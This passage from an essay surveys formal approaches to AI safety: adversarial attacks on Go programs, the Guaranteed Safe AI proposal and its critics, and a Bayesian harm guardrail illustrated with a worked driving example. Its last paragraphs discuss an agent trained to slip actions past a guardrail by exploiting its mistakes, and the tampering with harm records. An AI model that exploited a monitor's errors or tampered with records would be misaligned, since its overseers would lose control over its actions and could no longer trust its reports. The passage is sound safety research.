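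More random testing therefore isn't enough. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also mention a milder possibility, that people may drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them. Those drivers aren't trying to cause a crash, but like an attacker, they adapt to the policy's weaknesses.

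An ambiguity set protects against an adversary only if it contains the adversary's behaviour. A set built around recordings of ordinary drivers probably doesn't include that behaviour, and widening the set to include it leads back to worst-case planning and its large gaps.

The board game Go provides the clearest evidence that strong average performance can hide such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself. A second network, trained only to beat KataGo, won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman strength. Amateurs can beat this attacker, but it leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, and KataGo fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. Human experts learned to carry out the same attack without a computer's help.

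Training on the attack helps only partly. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions from the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, which mostly found new versions of the same ring. Go is a favourable case for defence because the rules are exact, the board is small and the program is trained from the start against an opponent playing to win.

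The comparison only partly applies to driving, because an attacker on the road risks their own car and can't practise against the real system thousands of times without being noticed. But someone who obtains the network can practise in simulation, and everyone who buys the same car has the same network.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees for AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. Their proposal, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, has three components. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the model or bounds the probability that it doesn't. A chance constraint with a certificate is a small example. M is the world model; the unsafe event, the horizon and ε form the specification; and the program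 that checks the certificate is the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks near the bottom. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, as do models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Since nobody can write down an accurate and readable model of a person, they suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check all of them. Reachable sets and RSS do this for drivers, and they share the drawback that fewer actions pass as the set grows.

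Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough by saying that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Finally, they say that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that using a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

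The last reply is convincing but limited, because a stated assumption is easier to check than a hidden one but can be just as wrong. The second reply is weaker, because a network may predict the world well even if no one can extract a model from it that a verifier can use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes to address this problem by having agents learn a predictive model together with an abstract, checkable version of it. It cites early work in which researchers could measure the abstraction's error.

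Other critics doubt that the programme is practical. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says one kind of proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but considers it uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. AI systems have since become very good at writing computer-checked proofs, which makes the verifier easier to build but doesn't supply a model of human cells.

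Some critics object to a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied to one of them that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of 0%, since the specification can allow a stated probability of harm.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the position paper's authors, asked how anyone could produce a set of behaviours guaranteed to include everything a person might do when an AI tries to manipulate them. This is a harder problem than driving, because physics limits where a car can be in three seconds, but no comparable law limits what a person might do after a conversation. Requiring safety under every possible response would rule out nearly every conversation.

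Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even if its safety is guaranteed, because the guarantee holds only in the world model. A monitor such as the one by Giacobbe and colleagues tests whether the real world still behaves like the model. This answers another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who argued that monitoring would be pointless if safety were really guaranteed.

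### A bound over plausible hypotheses

The second proposal, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), starts with many theories of how the world works, each with a prior probability, instead of a fixed world model. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted them well. Before each action, a guardrail takes the highest probability of harm given by any theory that is still plausible, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

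To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory about the other driver | Current probability | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yields reliably | 90% | 1% |
| Sometimes hesitates | 9% | 4% |
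| Never yields | 1% | 60% |

The average risk is 1.9%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action under a 5% limit. With α = 0.05, the cautious guardrail drops the third theory. The highest remaining risk is 4%, so this guardrail also allows the action. With α = 0.009, it keeps the third theory and blocks the action.

The theorem requires α to be less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the plausible set at all times and the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's estimate. The proof uses the fact that 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory is a supermartingale. If the three theories started with equal probability and δ is 1%, α must be below 0.0033, so the guardrail would have to keep the theory that the driver never yields.

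The data don't have to be independent, which suits an agent whose own actions change what it observes. But the true theory must be on the list from the start, and the designer needs a lower bound on its prior probability. If the list is long, α has to be very small.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated choice among ten actions with unknown rewards, where a reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the run. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent caused few explosions and earned little reward. With intermediate values of α, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The agent had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 5% confidence error would require α below 0.00005, which means the theorem applies only where the guardrail was extremely cautious.

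Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk of explosion per action, because taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Bengio and colleagues list the excess caution among their open problems, along with the amount of computation needed to find probabilities for so many theories. Another problem is how the system learns what counts as harm. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories, and it can block the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

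In practice, a neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, and it would make mistakes. An agent trained to get its actions past the guardrail would be rewarded for finding those mistakes, much as the Go attacker found KataGo's. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit them. Their theorem doesn't resolve this question because it assumes that the guardrail calculates the probabilities correctly.
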